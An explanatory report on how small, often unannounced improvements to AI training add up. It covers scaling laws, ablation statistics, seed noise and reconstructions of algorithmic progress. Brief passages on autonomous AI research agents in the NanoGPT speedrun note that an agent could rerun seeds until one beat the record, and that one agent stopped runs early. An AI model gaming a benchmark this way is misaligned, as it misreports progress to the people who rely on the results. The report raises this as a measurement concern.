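# Small, Unannounced AI Improvements: Estimating Their Size, Visibility and Diminishing Returns

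## What counts as a small improvement, and what diminishing returns means

AI systems improve through major releases, such as a new generation of the model behind a chatbot, and through a far larger number of minor changes. A *small step* is one change to an AI system's training, data, software or deployment that improves it by a few per cent or less. Developers announce few of these steps. Researchers disagree about how much of AI's progress comes from them, and about whether the gains shrink as the steps accumulate, which economists call diminishing returns.

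Small gains matter to forecasters because they multiply. OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put the cost of beating its score with his own code at about $73, a figure reproduced by Simon Willison (2026). That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) roughly splits the fall into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from engineering optimisations. He offers this split only as a sanity check. Even if the hardware factor were twice as large, a factor of 50 would remain, and no single product launch accounts for it.

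### Compute, loss and the scaling curve

A language model uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. During training, an algorithm compares these predictions with real text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The *loss* measures that error, so a lower loss means a better model. *Training compute* is the number of calculations training takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text and then *post-train* it, for instance by rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics problems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing when the model runs.

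Loss means little to a user, so testers also run *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by how well the model does on them. A *scaling law* describes how loss or scores improve as training compute grows. Dario Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) illustrates this with round numbers. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. In this example, each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points.

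A better method shifts this curve, so the developer reaches the same score with less compute. The factor by which compute falls is the *compute-equivalent gain*. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function *f*(*C*). If the old method needs compute *C* to reach some level of performance, the new one needs only *C*/*f*(*C*). The gain depends on *C* because some methods save more at large scale than at small. Training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods gives *effective compute*, the amount the old method would have needed.

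On Amodei's illustrative curve, a compute-equivalent gain of 2% adds about 0.17 percentage points (20 × log₁₀(1.02)) to the share of coding tasks solved. A hundred such gains add about 17 points.

### Where small steps come from

Single improvements are easy to see in nanochat, Karpathy's compact public code for training small language models, because he logs the changes behind each new record. The log, nanochat's *Leaderboard*, lists the time needed to train a model that beats GPT-2 on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. In February 2026, Karpathy doubled the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes between updates to its weights. The larger batch suited the model better and let him shorten the training slightly, and the time fell from 10,493 seconds to 9,922, or about 5%.

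Changing the data can be just as simple, but the effect can be much harder to predict. Karpathy had tried several times to replace nanochat's training text, and each attempt had made the results worse, before Nvidia's ClimbMix dataset produced an immediate gain in March. The record was then 2.02 hours, down from 2.76 a month earlier. If the new data accounted for most of that reduction, it was much more than a small improvement.

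Other improvements make better use of the hardware. Karpathy gained 4.3% by switching most of the model's arithmetic to 8-bit numbers, which makes each training step slightly worse but much faster. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests score them. The system sped up one kernel, a routine that carries out a single heavy operation on the chip, by 23%. This cut training time for Google's Gemini models by 1%, because the kernel was only one part of the work. The size of a reported improvement therefore depends on whether it is a percentage of one part or of the whole training run.

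A typical step in post-training is adding another practice environment, a simulated task that rewards the model for success. Some companies build environments that teach models to use a particular office program, such as the chat tool Slack. The size of these steps is largely unknown. Anson Ho notes in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, that developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to work out a reliable trend.

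Developers can improve the software around a model without changing its weights. This software, called a harness, passes files to the model, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code began as a harness for the company's own staff, whose daily use supplied quick feedback for the next revision. Finally, developers can improve serving, which means running a finished model for its users. A scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve discovered recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. The rule covers Google's computing in general, but any machine time it frees can be used to answer more requests.

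### Why outsiders miss them

A *low-visibility improvement* is one that outsiders do not hear about or that is too small for ordinary tests to detect. Improvements can have low visibility for three reasons, and each reason calls for a different method of detection.

Developers keep some changes secret for commercial reasons, and they withhold whole models as well as techniques. Outsiders can learn little from training budgets either. Amodei argues that companies spend all the savings from better methods on training smarter models, so training costs would rise even as efficiency improves.

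Other changes reach working systems without notice. Google's scheduling rule had been running for more than a year when the company announced it in May 2025. A *silent update* is a change to a deployed model or product that the developer makes without a new version name or a public notice. Users can in principle detect one by repeating the same tests at intervals, but this cannot reveal a method that never leaves the laboratory.

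A public change can also be too small to distinguish from the random variation between training runs. Karpathy ran his March training command seven times without altering anything. The models scored between 0.2512 and 0.2677 on his benchmark, and four of the seven beat GPT-2's score of 0.2565. The spread is about 6% of the average score, so comparing a single run before and after a change worth 1% would tell him, like the public, almost nothing about its effect. He recommends the loss on unseen text as a steadier measure, provided that the dataset stays the same.

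The same difficulty applies to a *capability index*, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and its GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Four points separate these two headline releases, so one small step is worth a fraction of a point.

### Four ways to count returns

Whether returns are diminishing depends on the unit used to measure them. The gain *per step* is the average size of a change. The gain *per month* also depends on how many changes arrive. The gain *per unit of research effort* compares progress with the staff, experiments and computing used to achieve it. The gain *per unit of useful capability* measures what people can do with the system afterwards, such as the number of tasks it completes for them.

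Suppose a team finds one 2% improvement every month for a year. In its second year, it finds two 1% improvements a month but needs three times the staff and computing.

| Measure | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per step | 2% | 1% |
| Gain per month | 2% | 2% |
| Monthly gain per unit of research effort | 2% | 0.7% |
| Coding tasks added over the year, on Amodei's illustrative curve | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |

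Observers using different measures could correctly say that returns have halved, fallen by two thirds, or not changed.

The effort behind real gains is seldom public, but some figures are again available for nanochat. In March 2026 Karpathy left an AI agent to modify the training code on its own. According to freeCodeCamp, the agent ran about 700 experiments over two days, and about 20 of them produced real improvements. Together these cut the record time from 2.02 hours to 1.80, so each successful change saved about 0.6% on average and took about 35 experiments to find. Karpathy wrote on Hacker News that a second automated round cut the time to 1.65 hours. That was a gain of 8%, compared with 11% in the first round, but he had also told the agent to look for ideas in a related project, so the two rounds are not strictly comparable. Economists would express *returns to research effort* as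 an elasticity, the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when cumulative research input rises by 1%.

Whether returns on training spending diminish also depends on the measure. On Amodei's curve, going from 20% to 40% of coding tasks costs an extra $9 million, and going from 40% to 60% costs an extra $90 million. Each tenfold increase in spending adds the same 20 percentage points, but the second step gains only a tenth as much per dollar. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei gives these "log returns to scale" as a reason for a company not to spend everything it has on training.

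Useful capability is the least regular of the four. Amodei told Patel that a smarter chatbot no longer helps the average consumer very much. In the same conversation he estimated that coding models were speeding up work by 15–20%, against perhaps 5% six months before, a level that he said "doesn't register". Long tasks can make a small step worth more than it looks. If a job has 50 stages and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, it finishes the whole job without error in 36% of attempts. At 99% per stage it finishes 61%. (The sum assumes that errors at different stages are independent, which real errors often are not.)

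### A hundred steps

If a developer makes 100 improvements in a row and each multiplies efficiency by 1.02, together they multiply it by 1.02^100, or about 7.2. The calculation is easier with *log gains*, the natural logarithms of the improvement factors, because they can be added instead of multiplied. Each improvement has a log gain of about 0.0198, so 100 of them add up to 1.98, and e^1.98 is again about 7.2.

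If the first gain is 2% and each later one is 5% smaller than the one before (2%, 1.9%, 1.805% and so on), the gains add up to no more than 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, however long the series runs. The log gain of a step is slightly less than the gain itself, so the total improvement factor cannot exceed e^0.4, or about 1.5. The developer achieves nearly all of that improvement in the first 100 steps.

In another shrinking series, the gain at step *n* is 2%/*n*, which gives 2%, 1%, 0.67%, 0.5% and so on. A hundred steps multiply efficiency by only 1.11, but total efficiency has no ceiling because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

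Smaller steps therefore do not by themselves imply a limit. Whether there is one depends on how fast the steps shrink, and early data can mislead about that. From the second step to the 88th, every gain in the series without a ceiling is smaller than the matching gain in the series with one. An observer comparing the two at that point would probably misjudge which had more room to grow. However, the absence of a ceiling may matter very little in practice. It would take about 250 million steps for the total of the 2%/*n* series to overtake the other, which is beyond any forecaster's horizon.

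Some kinds of small improvement have a limit, for physical reasons. Byrnes points out that a chip cannot be busy more than 100% of the time and a number cannot take up less than one bit. Improvements in hardware use must therefore run out on a fixed set of machines, though the work starts again when new chips arrive.

### Amodei's compute multipliers

Amodei made the best-known statement by a developer that progress accumulates from many such changes. As chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, he can see much that outsiders cannot. In a January 2025 essay, he calls each efficiency improvement a "compute multiplier". A multiplier of 2 lets a developer reach 40% on the coding tasks for $5 million instead of $10 million. He writes that every frontier company regularly finds many of these. Small ones of about 1.2 are frequent, medium ones of about 2 turn up sometimes, and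 very large ones of about 10 turn up once in a while. A 2020 paper from his team estimated the combined effect at about 1.68-fold a year, and his guess for early 2025 was about fourfold a year.

Eight small multipliers a year would be enough to produce that fourfold gain. But Amodei's "small" is 20%, ten times the size of the steps in the example above, and at 2% each a company would need 70 a year. He doesn't list the multipliers, so a reader cannot tell how much of the gain comes from the frequent small ones and how much from the occasional very large ones. The essay's argument also depends on a steady trend, since he uses the trend to show that the cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was roughly what anyone should have expected.

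Outside estimates are consistent with his figure but don't confirm it. Ho's best guess at Epoch AI is about tenfold a year including post-training, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Gundlach and colleagues tested well-known changes to language models one at a time and found that most gave less than a twofold gain. In their reconstruction of progress up to 2023, two large changes, both of which help more as compute grows, account for 88% of the gains on a log scale. This suggests that a few big ideas mattered more than many small ones, though the evidence comes from experiments with very small models and a long extrapolation. By contrast, modest records have added up in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible. Gundlach estimates the combined gain at about 1.6-fold a year in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026).

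Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a company keeps its chips 60% busy, then buys more, and utilization drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then bring utilization back up to 60%. The company can fairly count their work as a multiplier of 1.5, but an estimate that already counts the new chips at full value should not include it.

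## Measuring the size of one small step

Amodei and Byrnes both assume that someone has measured each improvement on its own, Amodei in giving his multipliers and Byrnes in worrying that some of them count the same gain twice. Researchers usually do this with an *ablation*, removing or reverting one component of a training recipe to see what it contributed. This is fairly easy if the component doubles efficiency but surprisingly expensive if it adds 1%, and published ablations are often too small to measure a gain that size.

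### The experiment and the definition

Researchers choose a baseline recipe and a target loss, and record how much compute the baseline needs to reach the target. They then change only one component. They retune both versions with equal care, since the old settings may not suit the new component, and train each version several times from different random seeds. (A *seed* is the number that starts a random-number generator, which in training determines the model's starting weights and often the order of its training text.) Finally, they convert the average difference between the versions into a saving in compute.

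*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) defines compute-equivalent gain as the baseline's compute divided by the compute of an equally good but more efficient model. The idea comes from a 2023 paper by Davidson and others, who used it to value improvements added after training. For example, the best older system for translating English into German took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train. A Transformer, the design behind most current language models, did at least as well with 3.3 × 10^18, so its gain was about 23. For a 2% gain, the baseline needs 102 units of compute to match a new version that uses 100.

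Gundlach and colleagues let this ratio, *f*(*C*), vary with the old method's budget *C*. They call the whole curve the gain function and its value at one budget the gain multiplier. A single published figure is therefore a multiplier, and it may not hold at other budgets. If one method's loss levels off above the target, no amount of compute will bring it down to the target, so there is no gain to measure.

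### From loss to compute

Training the new version at many budgets until one of them exactly matches the baseline would be slow. It is cheaper to give both versions the same compute, compare their final losses and convert the difference. The conversion needs a scaling law, which researchers commonly write as

*L* = *E* + *A* · *C*^(−α)

Here *L* is the loss and *A* is a constant. *E* is the irreducible loss, the part that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. The reducible loss is *R* = *L* − *E*, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls as compute grows.

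Taking logarithms gives ln *R* = ln *A* − α ln *C*. Suppose the new version's loss is lower by a small amount δ. To get the same result from more compute alone, the old version would have to cut its reducible loss by the fraction δ/*R*, and for that ln *C* must rise by about δ/*R* divided by α. That rise is the log gain:

ln *f* ≈ δ / (α*R*)

The exact form is *f* = (1 − δ/*R*)^(−1/α), but it hardly differs from the approximation for gains of a few per cent. Because α is small, a slight change in loss corresponds to a much larger change in compute. With α = 0.05, cutting the reducible loss by 1% has the same effect as using about 22% more compute.

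Suppose the reducible loss is 1.4 and α = 0.05. A compute gain of 1% then lowers the loss by 0.05 × 1.4 × ln(1.01), or about 0.0007. If the total loss is 3.3, the researcher has to detect a change in the fourth decimal place.

The answer depends heavily on the fitted loss curve. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.093 to modern Transformers, and with that value the same 0.0007 would be worth only about 0.5%. They set the irreducible loss at 1.9, while other researchers' fits to similar text range from 1.68 to 2.01. However, the conversion uses only the product α*R*, which is the slope of the loss curve. A researcher can measure that slope directly by training for longer.

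*Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to keep groups of rows in a model's weight matrices perpendicular to each other. With groups of 32 rows, a model with 360 million weights finished with a loss 0.0052 higher than an otherwise matching model without the constraint. Doubling the training steps lowered the matching model's loss by 0.062, so the constrained model would need 2^(0.0052/0.062) − 1, or about 6%, more steps to reach the same loss.

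After eight times as much training, the gap had shrunk to 0.0024. The loss curve had also flattened, and a doubling of training now lowered the loss by only 0.0345. Training with the constraint therefore still took about 5% more steps to reach the same loss, although the effect would appear to have halved if measured by raw loss alone. The longest run used a single seed.

### How many runs it takes

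Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds end at slightly different losses. If the standard deviation between seeds is σ, the number of runs each version needs is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

The figure 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. Assume also that σ is 0.0015. For the 1% gain in the example, *n* is then about 72 runs per version, or 144 complete training runs in total. A 2% gain needs about 18 runs per version, and a 0.5% gain needs nearly 290.

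Hardly anyone does this. Hu and colleagues trained most versions with three seeds, which is more than usual. They point to two recent comparisons of training methods, on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, that used one run per method. The standard deviation across their own seeds was 0.0004 to 0.0014 at 360 million parameters, so the assumed 0.0015 is slightly high for a setup like theirs. Even so, three seeds gave imprecise estimates. When they made the groups 8 rows instead of 32, the average loss rose by 0.0008, with a 95% interval from −0.0049 to +0.0065. At their measured slope, that interval runs from nearly 6% fewer training steps to more than 7% more, so it could easily contain a small step in either direction.

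The noise is far larger in other setups. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Giles Thomas (2026) trained a model with 163 million parameters and tested changes to it one at a time. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of any single update to the weights, improved the loss by 0.014, and adding bias terms to the attention layers improved it by 0.023. Changing only the seed in the original recipe improved the loss by 0.018 with one new seed and 0.038 with another.

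His baseline had evidently drawn a poor seed, which makes every change compared with it look better than it is. The standard deviation over his three seeds was 0.0155, and with that much variation the example would need about 7,700 runs instead of 72. Repeating a run with the same seed would not have revealed the problem, because when he did so on a different machine more than a month later, he got a bit-for-bit identical model.

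*Thomas* suspected that the starting weights mattered more than the randomness during training, but he had only three runs of each kind. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five of each kind for a 300-million-parameter model trained on a small dataset. Fixing either source of randomness reduced the noise only slightly. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied.

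Researchers can cut the number of runs by pairing them, which means training both versions from each seed and comparing results within each pair. In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026), pairing reduced the relevant spread by about 30%, enough to halve the number of runs needed. Even so, an experiment with three seeds at 79 million parameters could not detect differences smaller than about 10% of the model's perplexity (e raised to the loss), or roughly 0.1 in loss. Pairing can also fail by chance. In one comparison by Hu and colleagues, the seed that gave the baseline its worst result gave the altered version its best.

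The choice of test text matters at least as much. In the same study, three runs of one unchanged recipe differed by 0.0015 on ordinary web text, but by 0.059 to 0.106 on collections of code, mathematics and scientific papers. A change that improved only the model's coding could be many times larger than a small step and still go unnoticed on those collections.

A cheaper way to estimate the noise is to track one model's benchmark scores near the end of training. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes ten models of 1 billion parameters that differed only in starting weights and data order. Benchmarks on which scores varied more between these models also tended to vary more between the last few saved versions of a single model. The correlation was strong (*R*² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order), so a developer can identify the steadier benchmarks from a single training run.

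Skipping the check can invalidate a whole project's results. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) initially ranked recipes for adapting a model as though each would score the same if run twice. It later varied the seed and found that the variation between runs was about twice the error bar researchers usually quote, which accounts only for the limited number of test questions.

Small experiments also exaggerate the gains they find. With three runs per version and the assumed spread of 0.0015, a difference has to reach about 0.0034, equivalent to a compute gain of about 5%, to pass the 5% test. A true gain of 1% can pass only when luck makes it look five times as large. A developer who tries many changes and keeps the ones that pass will therefore overestimate their gains, and will also keep about 25 of every 1,000 worthless changes tried.

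This problem grows as experiments get easier to launch. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents that made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. They worked in a branch of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts steps and allows changes only to the training algorithm and its settings. Their best result cut the human record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2%. With so many attempts, an agent could try seeds until one beat the record. The contest therefore requires results to exceed a statistical noise floor, and the log lists 31 runs for one of the agents' earlier results of 2,950 steps.

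### What single components are worth

Gundlach and colleagues applied the method to well-known parts of the Transformer recipe. Their baseline was a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, trained on web text with 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They swapped one component at a time and tried at least three learning rates (how far each update moves the weights) for each version. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

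An activation function is the nonlinear operation inside each layer, and a position encoding gives the model information about word order. Normalisation rescales the numbers that pass between layers. The optimiser is the rule that turns errors into weight updates, and the schedule raises and lowers the learning rate over the training run.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
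| AdamW optimiser instead of SGD, an older and simpler one | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding instead of sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm, a slightly more complex normalisation | 1.09 |
| Best against worst of three learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |
| AdamW instead of Adam, its predecessor | negligible |

All of these gains are below 2, and the larger ones are probably real. On the paper's fitted curve, a gain of 1.17 at this target corresponds to a loss difference of about 0.05, three times the standard deviation *Thomas* found between seeds. A gain of 1.05 corresponds to only about 0.015, so the differences between schedules could easily be noise.

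The exact sizes are less certain. For rotary encoding, Gundlach's team found 44%, Sanderson's team had estimated 70%, and an earlier test by Biderman and others gave 10–30%. The benefit probably depends on the length of the text passages, and the 44% result used passages of only 128 tokens. Because careful researchers differ this much over a well-known component, a 2% figure for an obscure one deserves little trust outside the setup that produced it.

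These components are also a poor sample of the small steps that developers take every week, because researchers adopted them widely and wrote about them. Most are much larger than a small step. The paper's separate experiments on scale and on combining components bear on whether such gains last and multiply, but the single-component figures all come from runs of about 10^15 FLOP, roughly a ten-millionth of the paper's assumed compute for a leading model in 2023.

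### Weak baselines

Running more seeds does not correct a comparison with a badly tuned baseline. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examined new optimisers whose inventors had mostly reported speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. Many of those inventors had used the same published recipe for their AdamW baseline. Wen's team changed only the learning rate in that recipe, and a 100-million-parameter model trained up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as the best ones reported for the new optimisers.

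Giving both versions identical settings does not make the comparison fair either, because they may work best at different settings. The optimiser Lion works best with a weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned each of eleven optimisers separately, adjusting one setting at a time until no change helped. After this tuning, no optimiser beat AdamW by more than a factor of 1.4.

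The baseline's number format can matter as much as its settings. The training method POET beat AdamW by 0.031 in loss when both stored their numbers in a 16-bit format, as POET's released code did. When Hu and colleagues switched both to 32 bits, AdamW's loss fell by 0.149 and POET's lead shrank to 0.009.

Poor tuning can also hide a real gain. The agents in the speedrun often tested a new optimiser without retuning the learning rate, and Prime Intellect suspects that they therefore discarded some good ideas. A developer can never be sure that the tuning is complete. Gundlach and colleagues admit that undiscovered "golden" settings could shrink the gaps they measured, and cite later work in which SGD came close to Adam once researchers found the right settings.

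### Moving targets

Researchers who choose the target after seeing the results can choose the one that favours their method. In a separate set of runs by Hu and colleagues, POET led AdamW by 0.37 after 0.59 billion tokens, and researchers who stopped there could have reported a breakthrough. The lead fell to 0.06 after 2 billion tokens, and POET was behind at both 6 billion and 30 billion.

Judging runs before they finish causes a similar error. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and the loss then drops quickly, by different amounts for different methods. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of rival optimisers could cross several times during this phase. One of the speedrun agents regularly stopped runs before this phase began.

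Gundlach's team chose their target loss after training, setting it at 5.3, the lowest that every version reached. This does no harm if, as they argue, a component's gain is the same at every compute budget. But the estimated gain also depends on which curves are used. When they compared their modern Transformer with an older-style one, curves fitted across many model sizes gave a gain of 1.33, while individual training curves gave 2.7.

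### Operations, time and money

A method can save FLOP, or training steps, without saving much time. The best optimisers that Wen's team tested do extra arithmetic at every step, though good code can keep this overhead below 10%. At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW needed about 1.1 times as many tokens as these optimisers, so an overhead near 10% would cancel the gain.

One method that Hu and colleagues favour keeps the direction of each row of weights on a sphere and learns the row's length separately. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, it lowered the loss by 0.0128 compared with Muon, a strong recent optimiser. Muon would have needed about 22% more steps to reach the same loss. Each step of the new method took about 1.6% longer, so Muon would have needed roughly 20% more time. The slowdown hardly matters for an improvement of that size, but it would outweigh a 1% improvement and make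 training slower overall.

Counting FLOP can also miss savings that speed up training without reducing the number of operations, such as nanochat's 8-bit arithmetic. Gundlach estimates that such savings contributed a factor of only about 1.1 to the NanoGPT speedrun between 2024 and 2026, though the contest began with heavily optimised code. He also compares the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 with the $672 Karpathy spent to reproduce it in 2024. After he allows for cheaper hardware and fewer operations, a factor of about 2.25 remains, which he says could be anything from negligible to fairly large because the original costs are so uncertain.

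He adds that much of this engineering is valuable because it makes training larger models possible. In an ablation on a small model, its compute-equivalent gain would be close to 1.

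## Checking whether gains survive at larger scale and add together

A gain measured on a small model is useful to a developer only if it persists at the size the developer plans to train and when combined with other changes to the training recipe. Researchers have tested both conditions, and published gains often fail one or the other.

### How a gain changes with scale

To test the first condition, researchers train the old and new methods at several sizes, tune both, and fit a curve to each set of results. On logarithmic axes, each method's reducible loss falls roughly along a straight line as compute grows. If the two lines are parallel, the new method saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, and its gain is *scale-invariant*. If the lines diverge or converge, the gain is *scale-dependent*. If they cross, the new method helps on one side of the crossing and hurts on the other.

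Suppose the old method's reducible loss is *A* · *C*^(−*a*) and the new method's is *B* · *C*^(−*b*). Setting the two losses equal gives the compute-equivalent gain at any budget *C* of the old method:

*f*(*C*) = (*A*/*B*)^(1/*b*) · *C*^(1 − *a*/*b*)

When the exponents *a* and *b* are equal, the second factor is 1 and the gain is constant. When *b* is larger, the gain grows with compute.

Filtering the training text may help only at small scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a study that found filtering helps when compute is scarce, but no filtering is best when there is enough compute.

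Fitted curves are too imprecise to show whether a small improvement will survive at larger scale. Suppose a change is worth 2% in a run of 10^16 FLOP and the old method's exponent is 0.093. If the new method's exponent is just 0.00014 lower, the whole gain disappears by 10^22 FLOP. Good published fits have errors of up to 0.001, several times that difference. A developer has to test the change close to the final size, or test many changes at once.

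### The Transformer and its later refinements

Large changes are easier to track across model sizes. Before the Transformer, language models usually used the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, modern Transformers and a "retro" Transformer at a range of sizes. The retro version restored the older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The fitted scaling exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one.

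The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. With these exponents, 1 − *a*/*b* is 0.28, so under the formula the Transformer's advantage grows 1.9-fold each time the LSTM's budget grows tenfold. The LSTM needs about 100 times as much compute to reach the harder target, so the formula makes the advantage about 3.6 times larger, which is nearly the same as the rise from 7.9 to 29.

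The later refinements hardly changed the exponent, and neither did the switch from SGD to Adam. Gundlach's team therefore treats the gains from both as scale-invariant.

### Rebuilding eleven years of progress

The team used these curves to estimate how much more efficient training became between 2012 and 2023. They assumed that the compute used to train notable models followed its historical trend, which reached 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in 2023, and extrapolated each curve to that amount.

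Their reconstruction includes a second scale-dependent change, in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and others at OpenAI advised putting most of it into the model. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and others at Google DeepMind corrected this with a model called Chinchilla, and recommended increasing both by about the same factor. The two rules give nearly the same split at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested, so the error made little difference until training runs became much bigger.

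| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All scale-invariant changes together | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes thus account for 88% of the log gain. Even the 2.6 in the third row comes mostly from one idea, mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. The team credits these models with a factor of 2, based on other studies, which leaves about 1.3 for all the refinements the team tested itself. A developer who had stayed at 10^16 FLOP throughout would have gained only about 20-fold in total.

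An older and better-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), is much higher. Anson Ho and colleagues fitted an equation to hundreds of published models and, as Gundlach and colleagues report it, estimated a gain of roughly 22,000-fold, which is 6.5 times the reconstruction's total. Better data, better tokenizers (the software that cuts text into tokens), an error in the exponents or a long tail of untested improvements could each explain the difference. An earlier version of the reconstruction ran to 2025 and gave a total above 20,000, which some commentaries still quote.

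### How firm the 88% is

The large figures come from small models, with none of the Transformers exceeding 29 million parameters, and the curves extend at least four orders of magnitude beyond the data. Gundlach's team varied the measured gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction. With the curves held fixed at 10^16 FLOP, where the team has data, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two big changes accounted for most of the log gain throughout, so the ranking is much more robust than the total.

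The table may also understate the refinements' contribution. By the formula above, the small difference between exponents of 0.089 and 0.093 would roughly double their combined gain between 10^15 and 10^22 FLOP. Doubling the 2.6 in the table would raise the scale-invariant share from 12% to about 19%. If small steps instead accounted for the entire 6.5-fold gap with the older estimate, on top of the original 2.6, they would supply 28% of the 22,000-fold gain on a log scale.

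Forethought, however, cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. If either is right, mixture-of-experts is a third big idea whose benefit depends on scale, and small steps account for an even smaller share of the gains.

The starting point matters more than any of this. The switch to Transformers happened once, in 2017, and accounts for most of any total that begins with LSTMs. Without it, the table leaves a gain of about 9.5, of which 58% comes from Chinchilla's correction and 42% from the scale-invariant changes. The starting point also affects the measured rate of improvement. Gundlach's team imagines a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers with no new ideas after the first. The series appears to improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs,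 because the Transformer's existing advantage keeps growing with compute, but it shows no improvement when measured against ordinary Transformers.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the successful ideas were ones that work best at scale because developers were scaling up and had little reason to look for others. If so, a company with a fixed amount of compute might discover improvements for small training runs that nobody has looked for yet. Past discoveries would then be a poor guide for forecasting how many small gains remain.

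### What the reconstruction leaves out

Gundlach's team ran no experiments on training data, and the period they cover ends before reasoning models and the recent growth of post-training. Data may be the most serious omission. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Han chose one public training recipe and one public text collection to represent each stage of progress from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 over the oldest data, while the newest recipe gave a gain of 3.7 over the oldest recipe.

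Each new collection combines many choices about which pages to gather, how to extract their text and what to discard. Some of the 12-fold gain therefore probably comes from small improvements, though the experiment does not separate their effects. The gain may also shrink in larger models. Patel and Han argue that a small model has limited capacity and needs carefully chosen text, whereas a large one can learn from almost anything useful, and strict filtering would mean training it on the same pages many times. They add, as Gundlach does about engineering, that small tests miss the value of work that makes larger runs possible.

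Steven Byrnes divides the same history differently in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He accepts the importance of the Transformer and of Chinchilla's correction, and guesses that all other improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 come to less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year. He allows up to 3-fold for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5-fold for five of the changes in Gundlach's study, and another 2-fold for tricks the study ignored. He puts data, methods for handling long passages, and engineering for particular hardware in separate categories, along with changes such as tool use, which let a model do new things and have no obvious value in compute.

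A rate of 30% a year would still amount to 13 steps of 2%. Byrnes also notes that the reconstruction explains nearly all of the older estimate even though it leaves out the methods for long passages, which he thinks were very important. Some of the reconstruction's figures are therefore presumably too high.

Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks better data and scale-dependent changes both matter, but neither fully explains the observed progress. Models improved over the year before he wrote, even though training compute grew little. Scale-dependent methods can't easily explain that, because their advantage grows only when compute does.

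### Bias in estimates from published models

The older estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, uses an equation that relates a model's loss to its size, its training data and the calendar year. The rate of progress is the effect of one more year divided by the effect of more data or a larger model. This method treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled, although some have better methods than others.

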